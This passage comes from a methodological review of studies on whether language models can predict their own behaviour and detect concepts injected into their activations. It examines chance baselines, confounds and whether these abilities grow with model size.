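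The 50% baseline is correct for the difficulty task, as long as the model gives a valid ranking. The model ranks four questions from easiest to hardest, and its score is the share of the six pairs it orders correctly. A random order gets half of them right on average. This was the only task on which larger models had a clear advantage, scoring around 70% against 60% for smaller ones.

Part of that advantage may come from format, because smaller models more often gave invalid replies, which scored zero. A model that orders 68% of pairs correctly in its valid rankings but gives an invalid ranking 12% of the time would score about 60%. Ezra and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score that leaves out invalid rankings, which is better for comparing models of different sizes.

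The larger models' task was also somewhat different. The test ranked questions that a model had answered correctly as easier than those it had got wrong, and ordered the questions within each group by the number of tokens the model had used. Strong models answer most of these questions correctly, so the ranking for them depends mainly on the length of their answers. Because the questions range from abstract algebra to general trivia, a model could also do fairly well by ranking them by how hard they are for everyone.

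Across all 15 models, the average score correlated at 0.59 with general ability, estimated from nine public benchmarks. If we treat the models as independent, this correlation is statistically significant (p is about 0.02), with a 95% interval from roughly 0.11 to 0.85. Ezra and colleagues describe it as "not very high" and see no clear correspondence, but Gemini and Qwen look more like exceptions to a moderate upward trend than evidence against one. However, two of the three tasks behind the average have doubtful baselines.

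### Using another model as the baseline

Binder and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing a chance level by asking whether a second model could make the same predictions. They trained a model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted features of its own answers 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. (These scores are not near chance just because they are close to 50%, since a question about the second character of an answer has many possible answers.)

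GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was generally too weak to work out an answer internally and then extract a feature from it. That would fit an effect of scale, but GPT-3.5 was also the oldest model, and they did not compare models of different sizes within a family.

The advantage did not extend to every task. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's suggestions or doubts (76.5% against 74.5%). Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Without special training, models may have no advantage even on short answers, as Song, Mahowald and Hu found when they tested grammar.

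A good score on self-prediction can also come from general knowledge about AI. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with that same behaviour at 0.28. Larger models' self-prediction scores could therefore rise without any gain in self-knowledge.

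*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. On the four tasks of its test, Introspect-Bench, models predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), even without being trained to do so. However, overall scores did not clearly rise with model size. Llama 3.3 70B came second of ten models with 66.7%, and Hermes 4 405B, from a different developer, came last with 55.8%.

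GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini come closest to a comparison within one family, although OpenAI has not published their sizes. GPT-4o scored 66.3% and the smaller model 61.5%. More than half of that gap comes from one task, identifying which version of a prompt produced a given reply. GPT-4o scored 47.1% on it and GPT-4o Mini 36.4%.

The chance level for that task is unclear. The main text describes five options (the original question and four paraphrases), which would put chance at 20%, but the prompt in the appendix lists only three, which would put it at 33%. With about 200 items, GPT-4o Mini's score is far above 20% but can't be distinguished from 33%. In another task, a model writes clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word. Every model scored at least 91%, so there was little room for scores to rise with scale.

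### Tests that don't ask for a description

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used two games in which a model does better if it can access information about its own knowledge. In the first, the model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate. A model with access to its own confidence should give the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman measured the correlation between these decisions and the model's earlier results on the same questions, after removing the effects of visible cues such as topic and length. The correlation should be about zero for a model without such access. The highest correlation for any model on any set of questions was 0.3.

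In the second game, the prompt tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and tells it to choose a different one. Any change in wording makes a model change some answers, so Ackerman also used a neutral prompt saying that the earlier response had been lost. The measure is

lift = (change rate after "wrong" − change rate after "lost") / (1 − change rate after "lost")

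If a model changes 55% of its answers when told they were wrong and 40% when told they were lost, its lift is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't identify its earlier answers should score about zero. The best models made only about half the change they should have.

Newer and larger models generally did better at both games. But the models came from six providers and differed in age, size and training, so we can't tell from the results which of these mattered. GPT-4o Mini passed all of Ackerman's checks for self-modelling in the second game, as GPT-4o did. GPT-5 did poorly in the first, perhaps because it tended not to pass questions to a teammate even when that would have helped.

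Habits can distort tests of self-recognition as well. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could identify which model had written a text. Only four ever named themselves, and the answers strongly favoured the GPT and Claude families. A model that usually answers "GPT" will look self-aware if it is a GPT model. If GPT models are also the largest in the comparison, this bias will look like an effect of size.

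### Detecting changes inside the model

Other researchers change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and test whether it can report the change. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept such as "dust" and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, so the chance level is close to zero and the 20% rate is clearly above chance, though the ability is unreliable.

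Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. Among the others, performance was not strongly related to capability. Base models had no net success, because their false alarms were at least as common as their correct detections.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) disputes what such detections show. The researchers repeated the experiment with open-weight models and added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections, but they also often reported an injection on the added trials. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when the answer options included a manipulated prompt. They may have been noticing that something was unusual, without specific access to their activations.

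These results don't follow size either. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, although it has about as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels calculated from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. This comparison is the same kind of check as showing a model only the endings in the 2024 test.

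#### The closest test of size

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) compares three Llama and three Gemma models. It first shows that yes-or-no questions are unsuitable for small models. Injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B made it more inclined to say "yes" to everything, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift was almost identical for the question about injected thoughts (a correlation of 0.999). An appendix interprets this correlation as evidence of genuine detection, but the main text is right to read it as a general bias towards "yes", because a model that detected the injection would shift more on the question about it.

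Hahami and colleagues therefore injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. With five sentences, chance is 20%. Llama 1B scored no better than chance, while the 3B model reached about 65% and the 8B model about 88%. On a second task, choosing the stronger of two injections, the Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95% in order of size. The researchers conclude that the ability generally increases with scale, "though the trend is not strictly monotonic".

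These are the best scores over many combinations of layer and injection strength. The averages over all combinations are much lower, though they come from a version with ten sentences, where chance is 10%.

| Model | Which sentence (chance 10%) | Which injection is stronger (chance 50%) | Which sentence, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 30.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 41.6% | 34.7% |
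| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 44.1% | 28.3% |

Before training, the average scores still rise with model size, but those for injection strength are all below chance. A model that always gave the same label would score exactly 50%, because the researchers tested each pair both ways round. The models must often have chosen the weaker injection, or the injections must have disrupted their answers. So the rise from 30% to 44% means larger models were wrong less often, but it isn't evidence that any of them could do the task at a typical setting.

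Training the models to locate injections changed their ranking, and the 1B model then did better on average than either of the larger ones. A small model's failure therefore doesn't show that the task requires a large model. The same could be true of *I am a Strange Dataset*, where Thrush and colleagues suggested that more than 70 billion parameters might be necessary.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. The 8B model belongs to Llama 3.1 and the smaller two to Llama 3.2. The largest Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion total parameters but 4 billion active ones, so it counts as larger than the 4B model only if size means total parameters.

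#### The same model at different settings

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked the open OLMo 3 models to find the altered sentence among nine, so chance was 11.1%. The 32B base model found it 37.7% of the time when they changed its activations at layer 6 and 89.6% at layer 0. This 52-point difference is more than twice the gap between Llama 3B and 8B. A comparison of model sizes at a single setting could easily measure how well that setting suits each model rather than the effect of size.

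Rubin and colleagues also followed the 32B model through its training. After 8.4 billion tokens, it still answered at chance when they changed layer 0, so its later improvement came from more training, not more parameters. Yet a simple classifier reading its activations could already find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, and 37.2% of the time before training began, when the parameters were random. They conclude that locating a change may require little general ability to inspect internal processing.

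### Which studies vary size

| Study | Models compared | Did larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Three sizes each of Llama and Gemma | Generally, but the Llama order reversed after training |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B and 32B, mainly across training | Results depended heavily on the setting |
| Ezra and colleagues | 15 models from several developers | Clearly on one task of three |
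| Naphade and colleagues | Ten models, including GPT-4o and its Mini version | GPT-4o beat Mini, but the 405B model came last |
| Ackerman | Older and newer models from six providers | Generally, but mixed with age |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Nine Claude models of undisclosed size | The two most capable did best, with little pattern below them |
| Binder and colleagues | Four models from two developers | Not tested, though the weakest model had almost no advantage |

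Only the first two studies compare models of known size within a family, and both concern injected changes. The others mostly compare newer or more capable models with older or weaker ones, so an upward trend in those studies can't be attributed to size alone.

### Why one kind of self-reference doesn't settle the other

A model can check a sentence about its own words by reading it, but reading won't reveal an injected concept, because the injection leaves the text unchanged. A model could also locate every injection and still miscount the words in a sentence.

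The two abilities might improve together because larger models are better at many things, but one can also improve without the other. When Hahami and colleagues trained Llama 1B to locate injections, its average score rose about sixfold while its score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell from 49.1% to 46.7%. Ezra and colleagues found low correlations, often near zero, even among their three self-prediction tasks. If success at predicting refusals is a poor guide to success at predicting word associations, it is probably also a poor guide to success at judging sentences like "This sentence has five words".

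A researcher could test whether the abilities are connected by giving both kinds of test to the same models, across several sizes in each family, though nobody appears to have done this. If the scores were still correlated after controlling for size, family and general ability, that would suggest a shared skill.
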